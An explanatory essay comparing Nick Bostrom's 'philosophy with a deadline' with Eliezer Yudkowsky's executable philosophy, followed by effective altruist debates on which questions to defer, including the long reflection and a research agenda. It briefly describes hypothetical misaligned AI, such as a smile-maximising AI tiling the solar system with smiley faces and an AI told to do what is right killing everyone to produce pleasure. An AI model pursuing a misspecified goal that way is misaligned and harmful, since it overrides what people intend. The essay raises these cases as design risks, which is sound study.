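# Bostrom's "philosophy with a deadline" and Yudkowsky's executable philosophy

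## Bostrom's argument about which questions can wait

"Philosophy with a deadline" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase for the idea that some philosophical questions need answers before machines surpass human thinkers, while others can wait. Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, used it in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, shares the sense of urgency but draws from it rules for how to do philosophy, which he calls executable philosophy. Both men were asking how people who care about the far future should use their limited time for thinking.

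Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. A program that only plays chess, however well, does not qualify. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a profile of Bostrom for *The New Yorker*, Khatchadourian (2015) describes how this might happen if an AI gains the ability to improve itself and soon far surpasses the human brain. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of the future's potential value. Bostrom thinks an intelligence explosion could bring about either disaster, and it is the deadline in his argument. He sets no date for it, and on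 page 260 of the book he allows that it may be many decades away.

"Philosophy with a deadline" is the heading of the first section of chapter 15, "Crunch time", the last chapter of the book. In less than two pages (255 and 256), Bostrom calls for haste, as the heading suggests, but argues at least as much for deferral (postponing a question so that more capable successors can answer it).

### What a discovery is worth

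Bostrom opens with a colleague's joke that the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner could have accomplished something important and didn't. He calls the joke harsh, then gives reasoning that might make it partly true.

On Bostrom's account, a discovery makes a piece of information available sooner than it would otherwise have been. The discovery's value is therefore the value of having the information sooner, which may be much less than the value of the information itself. If another mathematician would have proved the theorem a few years later, the winner has only given the world the result those few years sooner, however brilliant the proof. A short head start can still be worth a great deal, most plausibly when people use the result at once, either for practical purposes or as a foundation for more theory. But if the result only serves more theory, Bostrom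 says on page 255, having it slightly earlier matters greatly only when the further work is itself both important and urgent. In a first endnote, on page 304, he concedes that some research is worth doing for reasons unrelated to its findings, for instance because it educates or uplifts the people who do it.

He then compares the value of the head start with what the same person could have produced by working on something else. In at least some cases, he writes, the medal might mark "a life spent solving the wrong problem", one that attracted people mainly because it was famous for being difficult.

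The comparison assumes that talent transfers. A superb topologist may be a mediocre analyst of AI risk, in which case the world loses little by leaving them in topology. The comparison also assumes that people can tell in advance which theories will lead to nothing urgent, but number theorists worked for centuries before cryptographers had any use for their results. Bostrom's remark about foundations allows for such cases but doesn't explain how a mathematician could recognise one. Grace (2015), in *Superintelligence 29*, the last instalment of an online reading group on the book, lists a further complication called replaceability. Whoever solves a problem early frees the person who would have solved it later to do something else, perhaps displacing a third person. A full account of the discovery would have to include all of these changes.

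On page 256 Bostrom applies the same reasoning to academic philosophy. He says some philosophical problems bear on existential risk, including several that come up in his book, while other subfields have no apparent link to existential risk or any practical concern. He allows that the fundamental nature of reality might be worth knowing for its own sake, and that the world would arguably be less glorious if nobody studied metaphysics, cosmology or string theory.

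Bostrom argues that the prospect of an intelligence explosion changes how best to answer fundamental questions in science and philosophy, because a superintelligence would be better at them than today's thinkers. So would moderately enhanced human beings. He therefore recommends "deferred gratification", which means leaving some of the eternal questions for a while to our "hopefully more competent successors" and working meanwhile to make it likelier that we will have competent successors. Elsewhere in the book he takes a similar approach to ethics, called indirect normativity, which means giving an AI a procedure for finding out what is valuable instead of a finished list of values.

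Bostrom gave Khatchadourian a more everyday version of the argument. Suppose that humanity has been digging a subway tunnel for generations, and you hold a small shovel. If a giant bulldozer will arrive tomorrow, you might do better to put up a signpost so that it starts digging in the right place. By this analogy, even a philosopher who has no interest in AI and only wants to know what reality is made of has some reason to set that question aside for now. The analogy omits the possibilities that the bulldozer never comes or that it crushes the diggers, which give Bostrom's philosophers something to work on in the meantime.

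### A worked example

Some made-up numbers show how the pieces fit together. They are illustrative, and none of them comes from Bostrom.

Suppose answer A is worth 10 units for every year the world has it, and somebody else would find it in 5 years anyway. Finding it now is worth 10 × 5 = 50. If a superintelligence would supply the answer in 3 years, finding it now gains only 3 years and is worth 30. The answer to question B, by contrast, is worth 100,000 if it arrives before the intelligence explosion and nothing if it arrives later, and humanity has a 30% chance of getting it in time. A researcher who raises that chance to 31% has added 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000. The work on B is therefore worth far more than discovering A, even though it very probably won't affect whether the answer arrives in time.

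In that comparison, the deadline only lowers A's value from 50 units to 30. It has a much larger effect on the questions that Bostrom calls eternal. Suppose answer C is also worth 10 units a year, but is so hard that unaided humans would need another 200 years to find it. If superintelligence never comes, finding C now is worth 2,000 units. If superintelligence is 3 years off, finding C now is worth 30, the same as A. The harder and older a question is, the more value a solution loses when superintelligence is expected soon, which is why the argument applies so strongly to traditional philosophy.

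| Work done now | Superintelligence in 3 years | No superintelligence | Even odds of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding A (otherwise 5 years away) | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Finding C (otherwise 200 years away) | 30 | 2,000 | 1,015 |
| Raising the chance of B from 30% to 31% | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |

In the last column, where the odds are even, C comes out ahead, which is awkward for Bostrom. A philosopher who doubted that superintelligence was coming could reasonably keep working on the 200-year question. Bostrom could answer that nobody can count on solving such a question; with a one-in-ten chance of success, C falls to about 100. He could also say that 100,000 is a small figure for an answer on which human survival may depend, since he presents reducing existential risk as our principal moral priority (page 260). If the figure is ten times larger, B leads again, with 5,000. Both answers seem fair,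 but the advice still depends on believing that successors are reasonably likely to come.

The 1,000 units are also the value of one more person's work at the present level of effort. As more people move to B, each newcomer adds less. Once the next recruit would raise the chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the gain is 10 units, and that person would do more good by finding A. In the second endnote, on page 304, Bostrom limits the whole claim to this margin. He suggests, much more mildly than the joke about the Fields Medal, that some of the best minds, on realising that their abilities may become obsolete, might want to shift to theoretical problems where it matters whether the solution comes a little sooner. He does not suggest that nobody should work on pure mathematics or philosophy, or that these are especially wasteful by academic standards, and he thinks it probably very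 good that some people follow their curiosity wherever it leads. A member of the reading group agreed with the advice but put a similar limit on it, saying that AI safety research might reach diminishing returns quickly, so it was worth tracking what each extra dollar or researcher achieved.

### Choosing among urgent problems

Urgency rules out many problems but doesn't determine which of the rest to work on. Under the heading "What is to be done?" (pp. 256–257), Bostrom looks for problems that are both important and urgent, where urgent means that we need the solution before the intelligence explosion. He also wants the solution to be robustly positive in value, so that it helps across a wide range of scenarios. Finally, the problem should be elastic, his term for one where an extra unit of effort produces much extra progress.

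Bostrom includes the test of value because solving a problem can do harm. His example is some technical problems in AI, whose solutions might speed up machine intelligence without doing as much for the methods of controlling it. Solving such a problem would bring the deadline closer and leave everyone working on B with less time.

Bostrom does not simply send people to the worthiest cause, because he also considers elasticity, or how much difference extra effort would make. Encouraging more kindness in the world is important, urgent and about as robustly positive as anything could be, but without a breakthrough idea, an extra person can do little about it. Similarly, many people already work for world peace against formidable obstacles, and a few more would be unlikely to make a large difference.

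A problem's elasticity can change over time, which complicates the advice. Grace contrasted the chapter with the view of Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, who compared preventing AI from turning evil to combating overpopulation on Mars. Ng thought the danger was perhaps hundreds of years off, but he also said that he did not know how to work on it productively, which is a complaint about elasticity. One commenter found this somewhat reasonable for technical work, since human-level AI seemed to require things that nobody yet understood. But overcrowding on Mars would be obvious, whereas the point at which safety work became feasible might not be, and might come too late. Bostrom has since made a similar point to Raskin in *Interview with Nick Bostrom*. He described a brief window for making a contribution, between the time an issue emerges and the time events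 settle it, so a philosopher can evidently be too early or too late.

On pages 257 and 258, Bostrom himself chooses strategic analysis and capacity-building. By strategic analysis he means the search for crucial considerations, ideas that could overturn our view of which actions help and which harm. For many of the most important factors, he says, we don't even know whether more or less would be better. Someone who misses one crucial consideration may end up like a soldier fighting hard on the wrong side. The search covers ethics as well as facts, and it has no established method. Since so few people had tried it, Bostrom hoped that valuable insights might be easy to find, which would make the work elastic. A reader in the group wondered how anyone could look for ideas that contradict their firmest beliefs without having to hear out every crackpot theory. The chapter gives no procedure beyond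 "difficult original thinking".

Capacity-building means assembling people and money that can be put to use once such ideas turn up. Bostrom wants donors who understand existential risk and recruits who care more about safety than about quick technical progress. He also wants AI teams that would abandon a promising design, even after years of work and millions of dollars, if somebody found a safer approach. He counts both insight and capacity as urgent because early gains in them may compound. He lists more specific work, such as technical research on AI safety, after these two on page 259, and warns that some of it would also help people build more powerful machines.

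Bostrom is only "relatively confident" that more insight and more capacity are good. In the third endnote he recalls the book's model of a race between AI projects, in which additional strategic information could do harm. His priorities also changed. When Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, asked him about the aims of the book, Bostrom replied that it no longer needed to win more attention for the problem. He said the task was now to channel the concern constructively and recruit very able researchers.

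Members of the reading group also asked why anyone should prefer robust projects. Consequentialists usually rank projects by expected value, which weights each possible result by its probability. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one project would certainly raise humanity's chance of survival by 1 percentage point, while a riskier project has a 55% chance of raising it by 4 points and a 45% chance of lowering it by 1. The riskier project's expected gain is 0.55 × 4 − 0.45 × 1 = 1.75 points, so it ranks higher by expected value, but Bostrom's test favours the safe project. One participant thought this preference for the safe project sounded like ambiguity aversion, a dislike of uncertain odds that is usually undesirable in a decision-maker.

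The same participant suggested a way to reconcile robustness with expected value. People may overestimate the benefits of their interventions and underestimate the harms, and this error will inflate estimates for risky projects most. If the true chance that the gamble helps is only 35%, its expected gain is 0.35 × 4 − 0.65 × 1 = 0.75 points, and the safe project is better. Favoring robustness then corrects for bad estimates and is consistent with maximizing expected value.

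This seems right but incomplete, and as the participant noted, Bostrom did not make the argument himself. His stated reason, on page 256, is to limit the risk of doing something actively harmful or morally wrong. He also asks for means that are acceptable from a wide range of moral views. A correction for optimism does not explain that requirement, which concerns disagreement about values. The correction also applies to his own recommendations. Strategic analysis was a large part of his institute's work, and a philosopher who concludes that the world needs more analysis is tempted to overrate it, much as an engineer is tempted to overrate a clever design.

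### From prediction to deferral

Bostrom told Bi (2025), in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, that he first thought of a deadline for philosophy in his late teens. He expected either AI or enhanced humans to make current philosophy obsolete, so it seemed more useful to work on questions where an answer now might matter more than an answer in a few hundred years. But his early published advice to philosophers had a different emphasis.

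In *Predictions from Philosophy*, Bostrom (1997) proposed a new kind of philosophy that aimed to make predictions. He argued that technology was advancing so fast that many empirical questions had become urgent, including some that bore on the survival of intelligent life. Specialists could not answer these questions alone because each one drew on several sciences, and society tended to leave them to politicians and the popular press. Bostrom thought the work needed polymaths, and that philosophers were good candidates because they had practice in clarifying concepts and their discipline had a history of developing new sciences until they became independent. Superintelligence was one of the subjects he wanted them to study. He put the chance that it would arrive within 40 years at more than 50%, and asked whether its makers could design it to be good.

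The paper already expressed urgency and gave a rough date for superintelligence, but it did not compare prediction with other uses of a philosopher's time. Bostrom presented prediction as an additional task for philosophers, as legitimate as the traditional ones, and declined to say that metaphysicians were wasting their time. Although he expected superintelligence within a working lifetime, he did not suggest leaving metaphysics to it. He left open whether all superintelligences would reach roughly the same philosophical conclusions or disagree as much as humans do. His 2014 advice to postpone some philosophical questions depends on them largely agreeing.

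In the 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking well, a superintelligence could easily surpass humans at it. In *Three Ways to Advance Science* (2008), he recommended advancing knowledge indirectly, by improving scientists' ability to think. A safe, cheap drug that improved cognitive performance by 1% would hardly be noticeable in one person, but if all of the world's 10 million scientists benefited, the effect would be about the same as adding 100,000 scientists. By 2014 he had applied this idea to philosophy and connected it to existential risk. He argued that the quickest way to answer philosophical questions was to develop better minds, and that the first task was to survive their arrival.

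One part of the 1997 paper is hard to reconcile with the later advice. Bostrom argued there that two classical armchair problems would soon matter in practice: whether a computer could be conscious, and whether a person would survive if someone scanned and destroyed their brain and ran a simulation of it on a machine. If people came to believe that computers could never be conscious, they would be less willing to let superintelligent machines gradually replace humans, and if they thought that the scanned person would die, they would be reluctant to undergo the procedure. Both problems are as old and as hard to solve as the ones that the 2014 chapter proposes to leave for later. But people may have to act on some answer to them before there is a superintelligence to consult, in which case they belong with the urgent questions.

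## Yudkowsky's executable philosophy and how it differs from Bostrom's argument

Bostrom advises philosophers on which questions to take up, but says little about how to answer them in time. Philosophers have argued about minds and persons for centuries, so someone who needs to know within a few decades whether a computer could be conscious can't count on that argument ending soon enough. Yudkowsky's executable philosophy is a proposal for working faster. He described it in the mid-2010s in *Executable philosophy*, an entry on Arbital, an explanatory website he helped start. Many of the ideas go back to blog essays on reductionism he wrote in 2008.

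### Usable in a program, finished in time

Yudkowsky uses "executable philosophy" to mean discussion of traditionally philosophical subjects that people can apply to designing an AI, or to aligning it, which means getting it to pursue what its makers intend. "Executable" has two meanings here. The first comes from programming, where a file is executable if a computer can run it. Yudkowsky wants philosophical analyses to be "effective" in Alan Turing's sense. A person or machine can carry out an effective procedure by following exact steps, without needing insight. The terms of an analysis must therefore help someone write a program. The second meaning comes from business, where executing a plan means getting it done. Yudkowsky wants adequate answers within years or decades, not centuries.

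Yudkowsky uses the time limit to justify a rule that many philosophers would reject, which is to treat reductionism as settled and move on. By reductionism he means that everything, minds included, consists of simple physical parts that follow mathematical laws, and that a computer could in principle do whatever human thought does. He offers no new proof, but he thinks physics has better support than any philosophical argument against it, and that people in a hurry shouldn't keep debating what is almost certainly true. He thinks they should ask how to reduce a puzzling thing, not whether to. This still leaves plenty of room for error, since most possible naturalistic theories are wrong even if one of them is right.

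When a question seems confusing, Yudkowsky asks which mental process produces the confusion. The advantage of this question is that it must have an answer. "Free will" may not name anything coherent, but people who puzzle over it are thinking in some definite way, which somebody could in principle discover. He compares this to a coin that has landed out of sight, where the uncertainty is in the observer rather than the coin. For the same reason, he refuses to be intimidated by a problem's age. But the answer may still take centuries to find, and he concedes that his method does not guarantee a quick solution. It saves time only if explaining how a brain generates a puzzle is easier than solving the puzzle, and that depends on how far cognitive science progresses.

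Yudkowsky considers the work finished when the question no longer feels confusing, rather than when a position sounds persuasive. This test is risky because someone who has fallen for a bad argument may feel no confusion either. He also asks whether any dissatisfaction lingers, whether the thinker has merely cut out the interesting parts of the problem, and whether they could write the code for an AI that would be confused in the same way. The last check seems the best, since other people can inspect the code.

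### Free will and the good chess move

Yudkowsky replaces the question "Is free will compatible with determinism?" with the question of what algorithm in our minds feels from the inside like free will. He sketched an answer in his 2008 essays but never wrote the tutorial on it that he planned for the Arbital entry.

A program choosing between tea and coffee might list the actions it can take, predict the result of each, score the results and perform the action with the highest score. While it compares the two drinks, it has to treat both as open. Its code and inputs still determine its choice, through this comparison. If the program could describe its own workings only roughly, it would report that it could have chosen either drink. If it then learned that physics had determined the choice of tea all along, it would run into a contradiction, because it had mistaken a label its planner attaches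 to options for a fact about the physical world. On this account, human brains plan in a similar way and run into the same contradiction.

Yudkowsky contrasts this kind of explanation with an evolutionary one, such as that people may have evolved a sense of free will because it was useful in social life. That would explain why brains produce the feeling, but he wants to know how they produce it. Even knowing how, many people would still want to know whether anyone deserves blame or punishment, and a description of the planner doesn't answer that. By Yudkowsky's own check, they have some reason to suspect that the description leaves out an interesting part of the problem.

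In his other example, he asks what algorithm would compute goodness, rather than what goodness is made of. He insists that every concept in the description compile, or translate into something a computer can run. He imagines modern philosophers working when Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess. They would write papers treating the "goodness" of a chess move as a basic property. A 20-page analysis of good moves in terms of "better" moves would not help anyone write a chess program.

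Computer scientists did eventually define good moves in terms of better ones, by giving "better" a precise meaning. They score a finished game as 1 if White wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black wins, then work backwards. A position with White to move gets the highest score among the positions White can reach in one move, and a position with Black to move gets the lowest score among those Black can reach. White's best move is whichever leads to the highest score. "Better" means "has a higher score", and every score comes from the rules about checkmate and draws, so the definition can be written as a program. Chess has far too many positions for any computer to finish the calculation, so chess programs look some way ahead and estimate the scores of the positions they reach, traditionally from features such as control of the centre.

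Those features invite the mistake that Yudkowsky, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, calls greedy reductionism. Someone finds one part of goodness that a computer can calculate and takes it for the whole. A chess program that scored only central squares would give up its queen to occupy one. With human values, the mistake could be fatal. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of an AI that learns to make humans smile, a goal that can be written as code, and ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

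### The quarrel with academic philosophy

Yudkowsky thinks AI designers can use little of what academic philosophers have produced. In the Arbital entry he blames philosophers' incentives, because they can keep publishing on a dispute as long as it stays unsettled. He complains that in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about, naturalists still have to argue that the universe is natural when they could be working out the details. He also thinks that many philosophers have never learned to tell which of their concepts could be turned into working code. *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline*, an essay on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, makes a similar complaint about journals. It contrasts publishable papers on Gettier problems, which are puzzles about the definition of knowledge, with neglected work on how a superintelligence could keep its goals while rewriting itself.

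Informed people dispute the premises Yudkowsky takes as settled, which is one weakness of his case. In a survey of professional philosophers that Bostrom cites, 56.4% accepted or leaned toward moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, and 27.7% rejected it or leaned that way. Some realists think moral facts are natural facts, but others don't, and it is unclear how physics could refute their view. Bad incentives may explain why a dispute lasts, but they don't show which side is right. Treating the premises as settled also prejudges questions that matter for AI, such as whether a computer running the right program would have experiences.

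Yudkowsky can reasonably take some premises for granted, because every research programme does, and a team that waited for philosophers to agree would never start. But he exaggerates how stuck philosophy is on whether a natural universe exists, since philosophers in the tradition of W. V. O. Quine have worked from roughly his premises for more than half a century. He could fairly reply that sharing the premises is only a start, and that he wants people to trace particular puzzles to particular algorithms.

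A concept can also be sound before anyone knows how to code it. Chess players in Poe's time could tell good moves from bad ones and teach others to do the same. Turing's own work is a more awkward case for Yudkowsky. In 1936, before there were electronic computers, Turing arrived at the modern concept of computation by analysing what a human clerk does when calculating by rule. Yudkowsky can claim this conceptual analysis as a model, since it ended in the exact description of a machine, but nobody could have applied the compile test at the start. The test seems better for judging a finished analysis than for deciding what is worth thinking about.

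Machine learning has weakened the test further. Today's language models handle sarcasm well, though nobody wrote a definition of it into them. Yudkowsky would still worry that developers can't easily check which concepts a machine has learned, since the smiley-face AI also learned its goal from training.

A reader who commented on the Arbital entry asked what was wrong with defining terms clearly and weighing the arguments for each position. The reader also wondered how anyone would translate "Are there unverifiable truths?" into the language of AI, or the question of when one thing is part of another. The second question can at least be translated, because an AI that models the world has to decide when to treat a collection of atoms as one object. But it's hard to see how translating the question makes it easier to answer. Yudkowsky claims only that most philosophical issues "worth pursuing"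 can be recast this way, which lets him set aside the ones that can't.

The method has also had a long practical trial. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, recruited mathematicians and computer scientists to work on how an agent should make decisions, how it should assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and how to give it human values. They made progress, notably on the second problem, but did not come close to solving all three, and by 2024 the institute had disbanded the team. About ten people working for about ten years is a small effort for such problems, so the outcome hardly refutes the method. It could also mean that the judgment people use to fit a formal system to a messy situation can't itself be formalised, in which case some of the philosophy that AI designers need can never be turned into a program. Either way, the outcome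 counts against the hope that a small, clever team can finish the philosophy in time, and suggests that the problems are hard for everyone, not just for academics.

### The same urgency, different advice

Bostrom uses the deadline only to choose questions, so a philosopher could follow his advice and still use entirely traditional methods. Yudkowsky also uses his time limit to decide what to assume, how to phrase the question and when to stop.

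The two also disagree about academic philosophers, whom Bostrom does not consider especially wasteful. Bostrom observes on page 210 that no ethical theory has majority support among philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. In the survey, deontology (the ethics of duties and rules) led with only 25.9%, ahead of consequentialism with 23.6% and virtue ethics with 18.2%. He concludes that moral philosophy is very difficult, and that nobody should write a favourite theory permanently into a superintelligence. Yudkowsky concludes from a similar proliferation of theories in metaethics that philosophers approach the subject badly.

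Their advice differs most on the eternal questions. Bostrom would leave some of them to more competent successors, while Yudkowsky would recast most of those worth pursuing as parts of the problem of designing an AI and work on them now. In his notes for the unwritten tutorial on Arbital, Yudkowsky considers "Why does anything exist?" as a possible homework problem. That question seems an especially strong candidate for deferral under Bostrom's argument. Yudkowsky might defend it as practice in a skill that AI designers need, but by Bostrom's reasoning the practice would have to be worth more than anything else the student could do before the deadline.

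The Arbital entry doesn't mention Bostrom's phrase, and there is no evidence that either idea came from the other. Bostrom dates his idea to his late teens, in the early 1990s, when Yudkowsky was still a child. But the two men knew each other's work. Yudkowsky contributed a chapter to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited, and they co-wrote "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" for a Cambridge handbook published in 2014. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thanks Yudkowsky among several dozen others, lists nine of his works in the bibliography and summarizes in a box his ideas for an AI that gradually learns what "friendly" means. He draws on Yudkowsky most in chapter 13, where he uses Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the main example of indirect normativity.

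### Choosing a procedure instead of an answer

Yudkowsky introduces CEV with the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. CEV extends this idea to humanity. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes were predictable and in agreement, and would need more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to prevent one. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled preference held by 60%.

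In chapter 13, Bostrom explains why designers might want such a procedure. Even hedonism, the simple theory that only pleasure is good and only pain is bad, leaves many questions open, such as whether two identical copies of a brain state contain twice the pleasure of one, and how much weight to give a tiny chance of an enormous pleasure. He thinks a wrong answer to any of them could be catastrophic. To illustrate with invented numbers, designers with an 80% chance of getting each of ten independent questions right would get all ten right only about 11% of the time (0.8^10). Bostrom therefore proposes a principle of epistemic deference: a superintelligence's beliefs would probably be truer than ours on most topics, so we should defer to it where feasible. CEV builds this deferral into the machine, but people must still settle the procedure beforehand.

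That choice still involves a good deal of philosophy. Designers must decide whose wishes count, and Bostrom's list of doubtful cases includes embryos, the dead, future people, animals and digital minds. He suggests starting with living adults and letting their extrapolated wishes decide whether to include anyone else, but admits that a minority might then block protection for animals. Designers could instead tell the AI to do whatever is morally right. But if morality requires the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering, the AI might kill everyone and use the matter to produce pleasure more efficiently.

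Designers must also give the AI a decision theory, a rule for turning beliefs and goals into choices. Bostrom worries about this more than about epistemology, because an AI might discover a flaw in its decision theory too late to repair the damage. For example, it might realize only after receiving a credible threat that being known to refuse blackmail could have prevented the threat. Designers must then decide whether people should review the AI's plans before it acts. Bostrom leans towards giving people a preview and a simple veto that they could use only a few times.

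Bostrom expects plentiful evidence to eliminate the effect of moderate differences in an AI's starting beliefs, but not of extreme ones. On page 225 he warns against ruling out in advance either irreducible moral facts or dualism, the view that minds are more than physical. If an AI gives dualism a one-in-a-million chance and then sees evidence that is a million times more likely if dualism is true, it should end up at about even odds. If it started at zero, it would stay there whatever it saw. Yudkowsky's rule about reductionism is compatible with this warning because the rule is for human researchers, who can treat a view as settled without giving its rivals a probability of exactly zero. However, they risk building their working assumption into the AI.

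CEV falls short of Yudkowsky's programming standard. In the 2004 paper, the AI does "something complicated" with its knowledge of a person's brain to produce that person's volition. Yudkowsky thought it hopeless to write this as an ordinary program, and expected that people would have to teach it to an AI that was already generally intelligent. He soon considered the paper obsolete. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he thought it had confused CEV as a starting process with CEV as a description of a nice place to live. Bostrom also thought CEV's terms were "miles removed" from anything programmers could express in code. He suggested that an AI with general linguistic ability might learn them, but understanding what people mean is not enough, since an AI could understand perfectly without being motivated to act on it.

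In Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky still defends CEV as the ideal goal for an autonomous superintelligence, but not for anyone's first attempt. If human-level AI is 20 years away or less, he thinks it wiser to first build a system for some limited task that removes the immediate danger, and to save CEV for a second AI. Time pressure has thus led him, too, to defer a problem. He would put off computing goodness, which is his main example of a question to recast as an algorithm.

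In the same entry, Yudkowsky in turn borrows Bostrom's idea of a "parliament" for people who are unsure which ethical theory is right. Each theory has limited influence and can use much of it on the decisions that matter most to it. Yudkowsky uses the idea to argue that under CEV a few people who strongly opposed cruelty to animals could prevail over a mostly indifferent majority. In 2023 he added a correction, crediting Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in the original version, in which a random member becomes dictator if bargaining fails. Suppose 1% of members want to create a hell for everyone else, and that it would be 100 times as bad as the heaven the other 99% would create is good. For the majority, the random draw has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would do better to give the 1% the whole future in exchange for a promise of no harm, which is worth 0. Yudkowsky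 agreed that this ruled out the random draw as a starting point. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, potentially including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV.

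## How effective altruists and longtermists sorted urgent questions from deferrable ones

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Many effective altruists came to hold longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Someone who accepts both faces Bostrom's question of what to work on before an intelligence explosion and what to leave for later. Members of the movement have answered it in different ways, and one early answer was to postpone much of the research on AI safety.

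### When to do which work

Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), argued that work on preventing a catastrophe can come too early. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe, then learn that another danger was greater, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord calls this nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help, so an hour of work is worth more later, other things being equal.

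Some kinds of work are exceptions. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains most by finding out early. The sooner people improve their education and organisation, the longer they benefit. Recruitment can compound, and Ord thought an early hour spent on it could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He also allowed that some research must be done in stages, each finished before the next can start, though he was least certain about this factor. He found it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction had ten times as much value.

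These preferences are close to Bostrom's for strategic analysis and capacity-building, but they depend on how much time remains. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts by Bostrom's institute, in which the median estimate gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. A movement with 25 years left can spend ten of them growing, but one with only ten years would then have no time for the research that the growth was meant to support. In his later essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to predict precisely when such AI will arrive, and that people should plan a portfolio of work with this uncertainty in mind.

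Katja Grace raised the same issue with her reading group in 2015. In *Superintelligence 29* she suggested investigating which work to do now and which to defer, and directed readers to Ord's essay. One participant proposed that AI researchers who considered safety work premature should say in advance what would change their minds, such as an AI passing some test of human-like performance. That seems a sensible condition for any deferral, since otherwise people can keep postponing the work indefinitely. Another participant rejected Bostrom's advice completely, arguing that the hardest problems in his book were about value, so a world dictator who wanted to reduce existential risk should slow down science until philosophy caught up.

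### The long reflection

Ord and William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped him found the movement, would postpone the largest of those problems, the question of what is ultimately valuable. They call the period when humanity would work on it the long reflection. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill describes the plan. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero. It would then put off settling other star systems or committing to one kind of civilisation while perhaps 10 billion people spent 10,000 years debating what to aim for. MacAskill suggested a million years in another interview. When Robert Wiblin asked him whether this meant giving entire planets over to academic philosophy, MacAskill admitted that the conclusion might look self-serving.

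Humanity would lose surprisingly little by delaying. MacAskill expects the Earth to last for another half a billion to a billion years, and 10,000 years out of a billion is like seven hours in an 80-year life. The expansion of the universe would also carry some galaxies permanently out of reach during the delay. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, cites Bostrom's figure of three galaxies a year, or 30,000 over 10,000 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, put the number that people could possibly reach at about 10 billion, so the loss would be 0.0003%.

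Like Bostrom, MacAskill wants humanity to survive first and leave the eternal questions to better-equipped successors. But Bostrom counts a superintelligence among those successors, while MacAskill wants people to keep the final judgment. He thinks it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell very capable AIs to find out what is right and then do it. He would have them supply arguments, and perhaps new moral experiences, but would transfer decisions to them only gradually, if at all. CEV would give the AI a larger role, since the AI itself would work out what people would conclude. MacAskill also hopes to learn from the debate, because if well-informed people with vast amounts of time still disagreed, he would become more suspicious of the idea that moral questions have correct answers.

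Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, objects that this plan helps least in the cases he expects to cause most future suffering, where events pass a point of no return and compassionate people lose control. If careful, altruistic thinkers end up in control of the future, he argues, they will already have avoided most of the terrible outcomes. Someone who puts off moral philosophy until the reflection may therefore neglect the cases where such people lose control while there is still time to prevent them. Gloor accepts that keeping options open has some value, but thinks other effective altruists overrate it.

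People may also have to answer some of the postponed questions to reach safety. For example, a world government strong enough to prevent every catastrophe might suppress the debate, so its founders would need to decide beforehand how much freedom to give up.

### The Global Priorities Institute's agenda

MacAskill also co-founded the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which opened at Oxford in 2018 to study how to do the most good. In version 2.1 of *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2020) made longtermism the institute's main focus. They asked whether the case for longtermism depends on a controversial theory of population ethics, the study of how to value changes in who exists and how many people there are. They also asked whether humanity's continued existence is good on balance, how to rank outcomes that contain infinite value,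 and whether a long reflection would be warranted. One of their questions for economists was when a planner should leave an irreversible decision to successors who will know more but may want different things.

Many of these questions sound as timeless as the ones Bostrom would set aside. His tests for what deserves attention now are importance, urgency, robustness and elasticity, and a foundational question passes them only if an answer could change what people do before the deadline. Whether humanity's future is good on balance is clearly a crucial consideration, because if it isn't, preventing extinction does harm.

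In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a GPI working paper, Thorstad (2022) argues that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. Suppose the risk is the same in every century. A civilisation that survives this century can then expect to survive 99 more if the risk is 1%, but only 4 more if it is 20%, so averting a catastrophe now gains much less when the risk is higher. The case for prevention recovers if the risk is high now but will soon become very low, so donors have a practical reason to ask how long the dangerous period will last.

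Infinite ethics is a weaker candidate. A full solution might overturn everybody's priorities, but partial progress before the deadline probably wouldn't. Population ethics is important, but Greaves and colleagues call it "fraught with paradoxes", which suggests that extra work on it would bring little progress. They partly avoid the problem by asking whether longtermism holds up under a range of theories. It should be easier to show that several theories recommend the same action than to establish which theory is true, and that may be enough for decisions before the deadline.

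### What cannot wait for superintelligence

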